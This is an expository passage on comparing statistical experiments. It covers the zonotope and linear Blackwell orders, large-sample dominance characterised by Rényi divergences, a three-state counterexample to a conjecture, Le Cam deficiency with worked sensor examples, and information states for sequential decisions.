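We can also narrow the class by limiting the number of actions. With two actions, a way of acting matters only through the probability of taking action 1 in each state. An experiment's zonotope is the set of all lists of these probabilities that the experiment makes possible. The parallelogram for the operator's sensor was a two-state example. P is worth at least as much as Q in every two-action problem exactly when P's zonotope contains Q's. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, traces this criterion to Blackwell's 1953 paper. With two states, the criterion is equivalent to the Blackwell order, but with three or more it can rank pairs that the Blackwell order cannot.

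Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. A scan shows where it is half the time and otherwise comes back blank. A tip names one of the two empty boxes at random. Someone who acts only if the tip names box 1 acts with probability 0 if the prize is in box 1 and ½ if it is in box 2 or 3. Someone with the scan can match these probabilities by acting only if it shows box 2 or 3. Someone who acts unless the tip names box 1 acts with probability 1 if the prize is in box 1 and ½ otherwise, which someone with the scan can match by acting if it shows box 1 or is blank. The same holds for rules based on box 2 or 3, and every other way of acting on the tip is a random mixture of these rules and of always or never acting. The scan is therefore at least as good as the tip in every two-action problem.

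With three actions this is no longer true. Suppose someone has to throw away one box and wins 1 if the prize is not in it. The tip guarantees a win, so its value is 1. After a blank scan there is a one-in-three chance of throwing away the prize, so the scan is worth 5/6. To imitate the tip for box 1 alone, the owner of the scan must never name box 1 after a blank. The same applies to boxes 2 and 3, so no garbling of the scan can imitate the tip, because a garbling has to name one of the three boxes.

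Blackwell's k-decision comparison covers all problems with at most k actions. P ranks above Q in it exactly when every way of merging Q's signals into at most k groups gives a garbling of P. If Q has at most k signals, none need to be merged, so the comparison is the same as the full Blackwell order. This is why a two-action bet was enough to show that Q was not a garbling of P in the three-state example.

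The two-action order also matches Blackwell's if no column of P's table is a weighted sum of the others, with positive or negative weights. Each of Q's signals can then be reproduced from P's in only one way, so the separate rules add up to a garbling. The scan has four signals for three states, so it cannot meet this condition.

*Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) calls the two-action order the linear Blackwell order and describes it in terms of posteriors. Blackwell's order requires P's posteriors to be a mean-preserving spread of Q's. The linear version requires only that, for every choice of weights, the weighted sum of the state probabilities in P's posteriors be a mean-preserving spread of the same sum in Q's. These one-dimensional spreads are much easier to check than spreads in several dimensions.

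When the states have a natural order, Chen also considers a weaker ranking, which requires only that the posterior mean of the state be more spread out under every prior. The numbers assigned to the states do not matter as long as they preserve the order. One experiment ranks above another exactly when it is at least as valuable in every single-crossing problem with two actions. This ranking agrees with Lehmann's order when both experiments have the monotone likelihood ratio property, but it also applies to experiments that lack the property.

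Chen shows that the linear orders also apply to problems with many actions if the actions can be arranged in a line so that, for every posterior, the expected payoff rises to a peak and then falls. Such a problem splits into two-action problems whose values add up. For the retailer from an earlier section, choosing how much stock to buy amounts to deciding separately about each further unit, because a unit's chance of selling never rises as the stock grows. The problem of choosing which box to throw away does not split in this way, because whatever the order of the boxes, the prize may be most likely to be in the middle one, and throwing away either end box is then better than throwing away the middle one.

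Xia applied the zonotope to a problem that does not look like a two-action decision. An employer cannot see how hard a worker works and pays according to a signal about the result. If pay must lie between two limits, the expected payments the employer can offer across states form a zonotope, up to scale. Xia proved that one signal always lets the employer motivate the worker at no higher cost than a second signal if and only if the first signal's zonotope contains the second's. This holds even if the worker dislikes risk.

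If the employer can also impose fines and cares only about which behaviour is possible, not what it costs, an even weaker condition is enough. The strict sensor from the section on Blackwell's theorem is not a garbling of the operator's original one, because that would require a negative probability. Payments can be negative, though, so the original sensor can still reproduce the strict sensor's expected payments. Paying 0.7 after the original sensor's signal 1 and charging 0.3 after its signal 2 gives an expected payment of 0.5 for a fine machine and 0 for a faulty one, the same as paying 1 after the strict sensor's signal 1.

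### Restrictions that change nothing

Some restrictions exclude many problems but leave the Blackwell order unchanged. One example is requiring every action's payoff to rise with the state. Any problem can be turned into one of this kind by adding an amount that depends only on the state, and this changes the value of every experiment equally, so their ranking stays the same. In the bet that pays +1, −2 and +1, adding 0, 10 and 20 to both options makes betting pay 1, 8 and 21, and declining pay 0, 10 and 20. Both payoffs now rise with the state, but Q is still worth more than P. Whether a problem is monotone depends on how the differences between actions' payoffs change with the state, so requiring each payoff to rise does not make a problem monotone.

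Requiring all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 makes no difference either, since one can shift and rescale them. Allowing only finitely many actions also makes no difference, because problems with finitely many actions can approximate any other problem closely enough to preserve a difference in value.

With two states, even restricting attention to monotone problems does not change how experiments are ranked. We can always order the signals by how strongly they favour the higher state, which gives the experiment the monotone likelihood ratio property. We can also order the actions by how much their payoff rises when the state changes from low to high. Every two-state problem is monotone when signals and actions are ordered this way, so Lehmann's, Chen's and Blackwell's orders coincide.

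With two states, it is enough to compare P with Q in yes-or-no decisions, each with a threshold for the posterior. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) shows that only the thresholds equal to P's posteriors need to be checked. Between two neighbouring posteriors of P, P's value is linear in the threshold. Q's value is convex, so if it is no higher than P's at both posteriors, it is no higher anywhere between them. Two checks are therefore enough to decide whether the operator's original sensor ranks above any given alternative.

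A similar reduction works for Lehmann's order with any number of states. Kim proved that, among monotone problems, it is enough to consider tests in which acting has payoff −κ if the state is below some threshold and 1 − κ otherwise. If P is at least as valuable as Q in all these tests, for every threshold, every κ between 0 and 1 and every prior, then P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order.

### Value without a matching account of noise

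Blackwell's order can be described in terms of value or in terms of noise that does not depend on the state. As the section on his theorem noted, an order defined by a class of value functions has both descriptions only if it can be defined by a class that contains the maximum of any two of its members. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* applies this to decision-makers who use Bayes' rule. Their posteriors must average to the prior, and the order can guarantee this only if the class contains every linear function of the posterior. Every convex function is a maximum of linear functions, or a limit of such maxima, so the class must also contain every convex function. Therefore, no order that ranks more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's can have both descriptions.

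The bet that pays +1, −2 and +1 illustrates the obstacle. In one problem the bet is compulsory, and in another it is unavailable. Neither problem offers a choice, so both are trivially monotone. But someone who sees the signal before choosing between the two problems is deciding whether to take the bet, and that decision problem isn't monotone.

This is consistent with Kim's account of Lehmann's order as noise, because Kim's noise depends on the state. The theorem concerns descriptions in which the better experiment's posteriors come from splitting each of the worse one's posteriors by a rule that does not depend on the state. In the three-state example, the middle state has probability 0.33 under both of P's posteriors. Under Q's, its probability is 0.38 after signal 1 and 0.29 after signal 2, and no splitting that preserves averages can turn either value into 0.33.

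## Comparing experiments by large samples

One can also rank more pairs of experiments for all decision problems by letting the decision-maker draw from each experiment many times, as a vaccine trial does by enrolling many patients. If one draw from P ranks above one draw from Q, then any number of draws from P ranks above the same number from Q. Blackwell asked whether the converse holds, so that one draw from P must rank above one from Q whenever two draws from P rank above two from Q.

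The answer is no, and the unranked sensors A (wrong 10 per cent of the time) and B (blank 40 per cent of the time and otherwise right) from the section on bits are a counterexample. With equally likely states, the best guess from several independent readings is right with these probabilities:

| Readings | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.968 |
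| 4 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

For these sensors, the error rates of the guesses determine the Blackwell comparison. B's n readings reveal the state unless all are blank, which happens with probability 0.4ⁿ. To imitate A, B's owner must then invent a record of A's readings without knowing the state. The probability of inventing a given record therefore can't exceed the smaller of that record's probabilities in the two states. These smaller probabilities add up to twice A's error rate, and 0.4ⁿ is twice B's, so the imitation works exactly when B's error rate is no higher than A's. B therefore ranks above A with two readings, not with three, and again with four or more.

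Stein (1951), Torgersen (1970) and Azrieli (2014) gave the earliest examples of experiments that are unranked for one draw but ranked for many. One of Azrieli's examples compares A with a sensor that is blank half the time. One draw from the sensor carries 0.5 bits about the state, compared with 0.531 for A, but the sensor ranks above A for ten or more draws. An experiment that provides more bits in a single draw therefore does not always provide more over many draws.

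### A sample size for each problem or for all

Moscarini and Smith (2002) proposed ranking P above Q if, in every decision problem with finitely many actions, P has the higher value once the samples are large enough. The size needed may differ from problem to problem. With two states, this order depends on a single number for each experiment, the smallest value of

Σₓ P(x | 0)ᵗ P(x | 1)¹⁻ᵗ

for t between 0 and 1. The lower this number, the faster the decision loss shrinks as draws accumulate. It is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

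A stricter order requires the same sample-size threshold to work for all decision problems. P ranks above Q in large samples if there is some n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, n draws from P rank above n draws from Q in the Blackwell order.

Let sensor C be like B but blank 70 per cent of the time, so that its number is 0.7. A ranks above C in Moscarini and Smith's order, but no sample size makes A better in every problem. Suppose a correct guess pays 1, a wrong one costs L and abstaining pays 0. If L is 10, twelve or more readings from A are worth more than the same number from C. But n readings from A never make one state more than 9ⁿ times as likely as the other, so if L is at least 9ⁿ, someone using A can do no better than abstain and get 0, while someone using C gets 1 − 0.7ⁿ on average.

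### Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergence

The stricter order depends on how much the signal distributions in the two states differ. Let p(x) be the probability of signal x in the true state and q(x) its probability in the other state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The logarithm measures how strongly a signal favours the true state, and the divergence is its average. The Rényi divergences generalize this with a parameter t, which can be any positive number except 1:

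Dₜ(p‖q) = 1/(t − 1) · log₂ Σₓ p(x)ᵗ q(x)¹⁻ᵗ.

As t approaches 1, Dₜ approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As t grows, signals that strongly favour the true state count for more, and as t goes to infinity only the largest ratio p(x)/q(x) matters. For sensor A, Dₜ is 1.47 bits at t = ½, 2.54 at t = 1 and 3.17 as t goes to infinity. For sensor B, it is 2.64 bits at t = ½ and infinite from t = 1 on, because a signal from B can reveal with certainty which state is true.

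The probabilities of independent draws multiply, so the sum inside the logarithm for n draws is the nth power of the sum for one. The divergence of n draws is therefore n times that of one draw.

### The two-state theorem

In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) proved that these divergences determine the large-sample order under two conditions. Both experiments must be bounded, meaning that their likelihood ratios stay between two positive numbers, so no signal gives arbitrarily strong evidence for a state. The pair must also be generic, meaning that P and Q have different largest likelihood ratios and different smallest ones. Then P ranks above Q in large samples exactly when its Rényi divergences are higher than Q's at every order, whichever state is true. They also showed that P need not be bounded as long as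 Q is, so the theorem covers B and A.

The comparison has to hold in both states. Suppose P gives signal 1 with probability 1/3 in state 0 and 2/3 in state 1, and Q gives it with probability 2/3 in state 0 and 8/9 in state 1. If state 1 is true, P has the higher divergence for every t. But if state 0 is true, Q has the higher divergence when t is above 2, because Q's signal 2 favours state 0 by three to one and no signal from P favours it by more than two to one.

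#### Why higher divergences are necessary

For t above 1, the function 2pᵗ(1 − p)¹⁻ᵗ is convex in p, the posterior probability of state 1, so garbling never raises its average. With equally likely states, this average is the sum inside the logarithm of Dₜ when state 1 is true. For t below 1, the same argument applies to the negative of this function. An experiment that ranks higher in the Blackwell order therefore cannot have a lower Rényi divergence. If n draws from P rank above n draws from Q, then n times P's divergence is at least n times Q's, and dividing by n shows that P's divergence is at least Q's.

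This also means that if a generic pair is ranked at one sample size, it is ranked at all sufficiently large ones, though not necessarily at the next size. A and B, for example, are ranked with two readings but not with three.

#### Why they are sufficient

Log-likelihood ratios add over independent draws, so the log-likelihood ratio for n draws is a sum of n independent random numbers. Mu and colleagues showed that P ranks above Q if, in each state and for every threshold from zero upwards, P's evidence for the true state exceeds the threshold at least as often as Q's does. Comparing P and Q across all decision problems therefore reduces to comparing two sums.

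Let X be the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true state from one draw, using natural logarithms, and let K(t) be the logarithm of the average of e^(tX). This is t times the Rényi divergence of order t + 1. By a theorem of Harald Cramér, the probability that the average of n such ratios exceeds a level a above their mean shrinks roughly like e^(−nK*(a)), where

K*(a) = maxₜ (ta − K(t)).

Higher divergences make K larger for positive t, which lowers K*. As the sample grows, the probability of unusually strong evidence for the true state therefore shrinks more slowly under P than under Q. For negative t, higher divergences make K smaller, which raises K*, so the probability of unusually weak evidence shrinks faster under P. For thresholds between the two means, the law of large numbers is enough, because P's average is almost certainly above the threshold and Q's is almost certainly below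 it.

Because the pair of experiments is generic, these comparisons hold with a margin at every threshold, so one sample size works for all of them. If the log ratios lie between −b and b and the margin is η, then 8b²/η³ draws are enough. Mu and colleagues say this bound is far from tight.

#### An example with a continuous signal

Suppose P's signal s is a number between 0 and 1, with density 1 in state 0 and ½ + s in state 1. Q's signal is a fair coin toss in state 0, and in state 1 it shows heads with probability p. If p is 0.625, Q is a garbling of P, since reporting heads whenever s is above ½, and tails otherwise, reproduces Q. If p is 0.63, Q is not a garbling of P, because when the states are equally likely, the best guess from one draw is right with probability 0.565 under Q and 0.5625 under P.

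P nevertheless has higher Rényi divergences at p = 0.63, so it ranks above Q in large samples. For example, when state 0 is true, P's Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.065 bits, compared with 0.050 for Q. A draw from P can favor state 0 by up to two to one, but a draw from Q can favor it by at most 1.35 to one. Even with only two draws, a guess based on P is right with probability 0.586, compared with 0.573 for Q.

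The divergences also determine how many draws from Q each draw from P can replace in large samples. Mu and colleagues proved that this number is the smallest ratio of P's divergence to Q's, over both states and all t. In this example it is about 1.2.

#### Other sources of information

For a generic bounded pair, P ranks above Q by divergences exactly when some independent third source makes P rank above Q once the decision-maker has that source as well. Sensors A and B are an example. Suppose the decision-maker will also receive an extra reading from A or B, chosen by a coin toss, and will know which sensor it came from. Choosing B then gives either two readings from B or one from each sensor, while choosing A gives either two readings from A or one from each. Two readings from B rank above two from A, so with the extra reading B is the better choice in every decision problem, although it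 isn't on its own.

Mu and colleagues also used the theorem to characterize measures of the difference between two distributions. If a measure never rises under garbling, adds up over independent draws and is finite for bounded pairs, it is a weighted mixture of Rényi divergences. Mutual information does not add up in this way. One reading from A provides 0.531 bits about a state whose entropy is 1 bit, so two readings cannot provide twice as much.

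### More than two states

For more states, Mu and colleagues found similar necessary conditions and conjectured that they were sufficient for generic pairs. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, proved a slightly weaker version. They gave each state s a weight αₛ, with weights that add up to one, and defined

D_α(P) = 1/(max α − 1) · log Σₓ Πₛ P(x | s)^αₛ.

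Either all the weights are at least 0 and below 1, or one is above 1 and none of the others is positive. If every signal is possible in every state, P ranks above Q in large samples whenever all these divergences and their limits are strictly higher for P. The limits include the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each pair of states, and quantities that depend only on the most extreme signal, such as the largest value of P(x | 0)/√(P(x | 1) P(x | 2)). Conversely, if P ranks above Q in large samples, none of these divergences or limits is lower for P. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) extends the theory to signals that can rule out some states.

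The conjecture placed a weaker condition on the extreme signals. It required a strict inequality only for ratios between two states and allowed ties in quantities that involve three or more. Farooq and colleagues did not know whether any pair of experiments meets the conjecture's conditions but has such a tie.

#### Liu's counterexample

Liu found a pair that does, with three states and two signals:

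| State | Chance of signal 2 from P | Chance of signal 2 from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/5 | 4/15 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High | 4/5 | 3/5 |

P is the experiment from the three-state example for Lehmann's order. The pair meets every condition in the conjecture, but P does not rank above Q at any sample size. Liu checked both claims in Lean.

Suppose the states are equally likely, one action yields 2 in the middle state, and the other yields 1 in either outer state. One draw from P is then worth 2/3, and one draw from Q is worth 32/45, or about 0.71.

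For n draws, the record in which every signal from Q is a 2 is the obstacle to a garbling. For any record from P, the square root of the product of its low-state and high-state probabilities is 0.8ⁿ times its middle-state probability. The same equation holds for Q's record of 2s. If n draws from Q were a garbling of n draws from P, the probability of the record of 2s in each state would be a weighted sum of the probabilities of P's records, with the same weights in every state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum satisfies the equation only if all the records in it have the same ratio of high-state to low-state probability.

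That ratio would have to match the one for Q's record, which is (9/4)ⁿ. For a record from P with m signal 2s, the ratio is 4²ᵐ⁻ⁿ. The two are equal only if 9ⁿ = 4²ᵐ. This is impossible because 9ⁿ is odd and greater than 1, while 4²ᵐ is either 1 or even. No record from P has the required ratio, so no garbling exists for any n.

Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, gives another three-state counterexample, in which two draws from P rank above two from Q, but no odd number of draws from P ranks above the same number from Q. With three states, a ranking at one sample size therefore does not guarantee a ranking at all large ones, even for a generic pair. Balsubramani's example does not settle whether the conjectured conditions guarantee a ranking at at least one sample size, but Liu's counterexample shows that they do not.

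#### What remains open

The two counterexamples refute the conjecture for three states. They don't affect the two-state theorem or the result of Farooq and colleagues, whose strict inequalities exclude both pairs. No one has yet found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient when the extreme signals tie. Liu points out that one could require every convex function of the likelihood ratios to have at least as high an average under P for all large n, but this only restates the Blackwell order. The conjectured conditions do suffice in some special cases, such as when the state consists of several yes-or-no facts and each experiment gives a separate, independent signal about each fact. One can then apply the two-state theorem to each fact and combine the garblings.

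Liu's example has limited practical importance. For each pair of states taken separately, Q is a garbling of P, so P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order. The same holds for any number of draws, so Q can be worth more only in problems that are not monotone. The record that P cannot reproduce also becomes rare as n grows, since its probability is at most 0.6ⁿ in any state. Finally, the example depends on an exact tie. Farooq and colleagues' proof of a related theorem implies that if a fair coin toss has any fixed positive chance of replacing Q's signal, P ranks above this noisier version of Q in large samples.

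## Bounding the loss from an approximately sufficient summary

A small change to an experiment can break an exact comparison. When one probability in the damaged sensor's table changed from 0.15 to 0.14, the sensor was no longer a garbling of the operator's original sensor. Similarly, rounding a measurement or grouping readings into ranges usually destroys sufficiency. De Heide concludes that some records allow no compression if the summary must lose nothing in any decision, but notes that a tolerance for small losses may allow coarser summaries. In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam proposed a measure of how closely one experiment can imitate another, and proved that it bounds the loss in every decision problem.

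### Total variation and deficiency

The total variation distance between two probability distributions p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of signals. For finitely many signals it equals

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation distance TV(p, q) is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no signal has positive probability under both. If a payoff v(x) always lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under p and q differ by at most TV(p, q). The difference is Σₓ (p(x) − q(x)) v(x), which reaches its maximum, TV(p, q), when v is 1 wherever p(x) exceeds q(x) and 0 elsewhere.

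The deficiency of P relative to Q is the smallest error with which a garbling of P can imitate Q, measured in the state where the imitation is worst:

δ(P, Q) = min_M maxₛ TV((PM)(· | s), Q(· | s)).

The deficiency is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. For the original sensor relative to the damaged sensor with the altered probability, it is only 0.007.

Suppose there are two states, and in each one sensor P is wrong 20 per cent of the time and sensor Q 10 per cent. If P's owner reports its signal unchanged, the probability of a wrong report differs from Q's by 0.1 in each state, so δ(P, Q) is at most 0.1. δ(Q, P) is zero, because Q's owner can imitate P exactly by reversing each signal with probability 1/8.

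*Complementary Information Sources* defines deficiency with the factor ½, which puts it on the same scale as payoffs between 0 and 1. Many other works omit the ½, which doubles every deficiency. Examples are *Additional Observations and Statistical Information in the Case of 1-Parameter Exponential Distributions* (Helgeland, 1979) and *Comparison of quantum channels and quantum statistical experiments* (Jenčová, 2016). In their convention, the two sensors have a deficiency of 0.2, and the bound on lost payoff is half the deficiency.

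### The randomization theorem

Le Cam's randomization theorem connects imitation with payoffs. The deficiency of P relative to Q, δ(P, Q), is at most d exactly when, in every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, for each rule for acting on Q there is a rule for acting on P whose expected payoff is at most d lower in every state. Equivalently, δ(P, Q) is the largest amount by which Q's value can exceed P's across all such problems and priors.

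One direction follows from the same simulation as in Blackwell's theorem, except that the best M now only approximates Q. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so in each state the expected payoff differs from the expected payoff with Q by at most the total variation distance, which is at most d.

For the converse, consider a game in which one player chooses M. The opponent chooses a weight w(s) for each state, with weights that add up to one, and a number u(y, s) between 0 and 1 for each signal y of Q in each state. The opponent tries to maximize, and the first player to minimize,

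Σ w(s) u(y, s) [Q(y | s) − (PM)(y | s)],

where the sum runs over all states and signals. Against a known M, the opponent should put all the weight on the state with the worst imitation and choose u = 1 for the signals that Q gives more often there. The result is the worst-state total variation distance, so a player who has to announce M first can hold the opponent to δ(P, Q) but no lower. The expression is linear in M and in the products w(s)u(y, s), so by the minimax theorem the opponent can secure the same amount by moving first.

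As in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, the numbers u(y, s) are the payoffs of a decision problem in which the actions are the names of Q's signals and the weights are the prior. Someone who observes Q's signal and names it gets at least δ(P, Q) more than anyone can get with P. So if Q's value never exceeds P's by more than d, the deficiency is at most d. Setting d = 0 gives Blackwell's theorem.

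For sensors P and Q, with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the largest loss comes from guessing between two equally likely states. The guess is right with probability 0.8 under P and 0.9 under Q, so no garbling of P can approximate Q with an error below 0.1.

The theorem also shows that little can be lost by using the much better experiment in Blackwell's three-state example, where the other experiment was almost pure noise but not a garbling of the better one. The deficiency of the better experiment relative to the noisy one is 0.0025. The loss reaches this size when the middle state has probability ½, each outer state has probability ¼, and the decision-maker has to guess whether the state is the middle one. The guess is right with probability 0.5 under the better experiment and 0.5025 under the noisy one.

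The worst state matters because the theorem covers every prior. Van Rooyen proves a version for a single known prior, using the average error over the states. If nine machines in ten are fine, the average error for the two sensors can be as low as 0.05, which P's owner achieves by tossing a coin after every "faulty" signal to decide what to report. This matches Q exactly on fine machines, and the error of 0.5 on faulty ones has a weight of only one tenth in the average.

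### Approximately sufficient summaries

A summary is a garbling of the data, so the data have zero deficiency relative to it. The deficiency of the summary relative to the data measures the smallest error that someone who kept only the summary could make in reconstructing the data's distribution. If this deficiency is small, the summary is approximately sufficient. By the randomization theorem, the deficiency is also the most value that the summary can lose in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. For other payoffs, the maximum loss is the deficiency times their range. If the best and worst outcomes are a million dollars apart, a summary with a deficiency of 0.001 loses at most 1,000 dollars per decision on average.

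Take the operator who has two readings of the original sensor and records only whether both were 1s. The readings have these probabilities:

| Readings | Fine | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1s | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Two 2s | 0.04 | 0.49 |

If the note shows two 1s, there is nothing to reconstruct. Otherwise the best rule is to report mixed readings with probability 0.58 and two 2s with probability 0.42. Mixed readings then occur with probability 0.21 instead of 0.32 for a fine machine, and 0.53 instead of 0.42 for a faulty one. The error is 0.11 in both states, so the summary's deficiency is 0.11.

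With two states, the worst problem is always a guess between them under some prior. This follows from a formula by the statistician Erik Torgersen. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Shuffled Histograms from a Retained Statistic* (Shvets, 2026) uses the formula to reduce the calculation to a search over a single threshold. For the operator's note, the worst prior assigns a probability of about 0.72 to the machine being fine. The guess is then right with probability 0.83 given both readings, but only 0.72 given the note, which is no better than always guessing "fine".

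When measurements are grouped into ranges, *Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) bounds the deficiency by the number of measurements times the worst error in reconstructing a single one. Suppose a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 1 in one state and ½ + x in the other, and the summary records only which of 100 equal ranges contains it. Redrawing each measurement uniformly from its range gives a total variation error of 1/800 in the second state and none in the first. For ten measurements, the deficiency is therefore at most 10/800, or 0.0125.

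For 10,000 measurements this bound is 12.5, which is useless because a deficiency cannot exceed 1. A better bound uses the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))², with an integral in place of the sum for densities. The survey *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* explains that total variation never exceeds this distance, and that the squared distance for independent measurements is at most the sum of the squared distances for each measurement. The bound therefore grows only with the square root of n, and is about 0.15 for 10,000 measurements.

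The Le Cam distance between two experiments is the larger of their two deficiencies. It is zero if each experiment is a garbling of the other. When one approximation follows another, the total error is at most the sum of their separate errors. The distance between a summary and its data is the summary's deficiency relative to the data.

### Replacing a large sample with one Gaussian observation

Statisticians use Le Cam's distance to justify replacing a complicated experiment with a simpler one. In the easiest case, the replacement loses nothing. For example, the average of n normal (Gaussian) measurements with variance 1 is sufficient for their mean, so the whole sample is equivalent to a single normal observation with the same mean and variance 1/n.

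For coin tosses the replacement is approximate. The sufficient statistic is the number of heads in n tosses, which has mean np and variance np(1 − p), where p is the chance of heads. One can approximate a normal observation with this mean and variance by adding random noise between −½ and ½ to the count, and go back by rounding the normal observation to the nearest whole number. Neither step requires knowing p. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the distribution of the count with noise is within about 0.02 of the normal distribution in total variation.

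The survey reports a general bound by Andrew Carter for n draws that fall into m categories. If no category is more than R times as likely as another, the Le Cam distance between the counts and a matching Gaussian observation is at most

C m ln m / √n,

where C depends only on R. A statistician can therefore find a good rule for the Gaussian problem and apply it to the counts after adding noise, with a loss that vanishes as n grows.

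Such approximations often start from an estimator whose error is nearly normal in large samples. Near-normality is not enough by itself, because a count and a normal variable can have almost the same cumulative distribution and still be at total variation distance 1, since the count takes only whole values and the normal variable takes them with probability zero. *Asymptotic inference in a stationary quantum time series* (2025) solves this by adding a little noise to the estimator. If the error approaches a normal distribution at a uniform rate over all states, the paper's argument bounds the deficiency of the data relative to the corresponding Gaussian observation. The Gaussian observation may still be less informative than the data. For example, the median of a large normal sample is nearly normal, but its variance is about 57 per cent higher than the average's.

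#### The value of one more observation

Deficiency can also help decide when to stop collecting data. For normal measurements with a known spread, Helgeland gives the deficiency of n observations relative to n + 1 as about 0.48/n, or 0.24/n with the factor ½ included. If each observation reduces the payoff by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, taking more than about 240 observations is not worthwhile for any decision about the mean.

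Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, showed that the value of another observation need not fade in this way when the set of states is large enough. In an example of his that Helgeland describes, each observation is an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, except that one unknown position always comes up heads. After n observations, about one in 2ⁿ of the other positions has also shown only heads, and another observation eliminates about half of these. Suppose the decision-maker must list possible positions, and the list has room for only as many as n + 1 observations would leave. With n + 1 observations, the list almost always includes the right position, but with n it does only about half the time. The deficiency is therefore at least ½, however large n is.

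### Computing the deficiency

Any garbling rule gives an upper bound on the deficiency, and any decision problem gives a lower bound. If the two bounds agree, as they did for the sensors, they equal the deficiency. For finite tables, *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025) describes a linear programme that finds the exact value. Its unknowns are the entries of M, the size of each error and the worst-state total, which the programme minimizes. Van Rooyen gives a similar programme for a fixed prior, but its objective omits the ½, so the deficiency is half the result.

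The tables can be too large to compute with. A sensor that takes 20 binary readings has about a million possible records, so a rule that turns one such sensor's records into another's has about 10¹² entries. If the readings are independent given the state, replacing each record with its number of 1s reduces the table to 441 entries without changing the deficiency. Exact values of the deficiency are rarely available without such a reduction.

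When there are more than two states, good imitations for each pair of states may not combine into a good imitation for all of them. Shvets gives an example with three states, in which the data reveal the state and the summary is constant. A coin toss between any two states imitates the data for that pair with an error of ½, but the best imitation for all three names a state at random and has an error of 2/3.

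Shvets then calculated this effect for a privacy method that collects messages from n people and publishes only how many of each kind it received. In one model, an analyst keeps only the count of one kind of message, and the deficiency is C/√n plus smaller terms. Shvets found the exact C for three hypotheses about the messages and, with computer-assisted proofs, for four. For longer lists of hypotheses, C can come arbitrarily close to twice the largest C for any pair of those hypotheses. It is still not known whether C can exceed twice that value.

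### When the worst case is irrelevant

A large deficiency shows only that the summary would make some decision worse. The operator's one-bit note has a deficiency of 0.16 if it records whether both readings were 2s, and 0.11 if it records whether both were 1s. Yet recording whether both were 2s is better for the operator whose running cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5.

One can define deficiency for a narrower class of problems by counting only the losses in that class. Torgersen's *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* does this for monotone decision problems. If P has the monotone likelihood ratio property, its deficiency for these problems is at most d exactly when it is at most d for every pair of states taken separately. This result extends Lehmann's order to approximate comparisons and avoids the difficulty of combining the pairs. In the three-state example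 for Lehmann's order, P has a deficiency of 0.05 relative to Q over all problems, but zero over monotone ones.

Torgersen also points to earlier work on problems with a limited number of actions. This restriction can matter a lot. In the example of the three boxes, the scan's deficiency relative to the tip is zero for two-action problems but 1/6 for all problems. Someone who has the scan instead of the tip loses exactly 1/6 when choosing which box to throw away.

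## What must be remembered when decisions follow one another

Remembering only the best action is enough for one known decision, but not when more decisions follow, because the best action for the first may contain no information that helps with the later ones.

The usual example is the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces to Bakker's 2001 work. A cue at the start of a corridor shows whether the reward is to the left or the right of the junction at the end. Until the junction, the best action is to walk on, whatever the cue was. There, a walker who remembers the cue always finds the reward, while one who sees only the current surroundings has to guess. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) puts their expected payoffs at 1 and 0.5, respectively. The walker must therefore remember one bit down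 the whole corridor, although no action there depends on it.

With R equally likely cues, the walker must carry log₂ R bits. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trained neural networks to imitate an expert in such mazes. In the networks that learned the task, the memory held at least log₂ R bits throughout the corridor and none after the junction. Most of these networks held exactly log₂ R bits in the corridor.

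### Information states

Suppose that at each step t the decision-maker has a history Hₜ of past observations and actions, takes an action and receives a payoff Rₜ and a new observation. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a summary Zₜ of the history an information state if it meets two requirements for every possible action:

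- Given Zₜ, the rest of the history does not change the expected payoff Rₜ.
- Given Zₜ, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of the next summary, Zₜ₊₁.

In the T-maze, a record of only the best current action fails the second requirement one step before the junction. The history determines whether the next best action is "left" or "right", but the record "walk on" leaves both equally likely. A record of the walker's position and the cue meets both requirements.

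The proof that an information state is enough for optimal choice works backwards from the last step. There, only the immediate payoff matters, and by the first requirement its expected value depends on the history only through Z. Now suppose that from step t + 1 onwards the best attainable total payoff is a function Vₜ₊₁ of the summary alone. The best total from taking action a at step t is then

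Qₜ(z, a) = E[Rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(Zₜ₊₁) | Zₜ = z, action a].

The first requirement ensures that the first term depends on the history only through the summary, and the second requirement does the same for the second term. The best action maximizes Qₜ(z, a), and the maximum, Vₜ(z), also depends only on the summary. Repeating this argument one step earlier each time extends the result back to the first decision. Subramanian and colleagues extend it to discounted problems with no final step by cutting them off at a distant step, after which little payoff remains.

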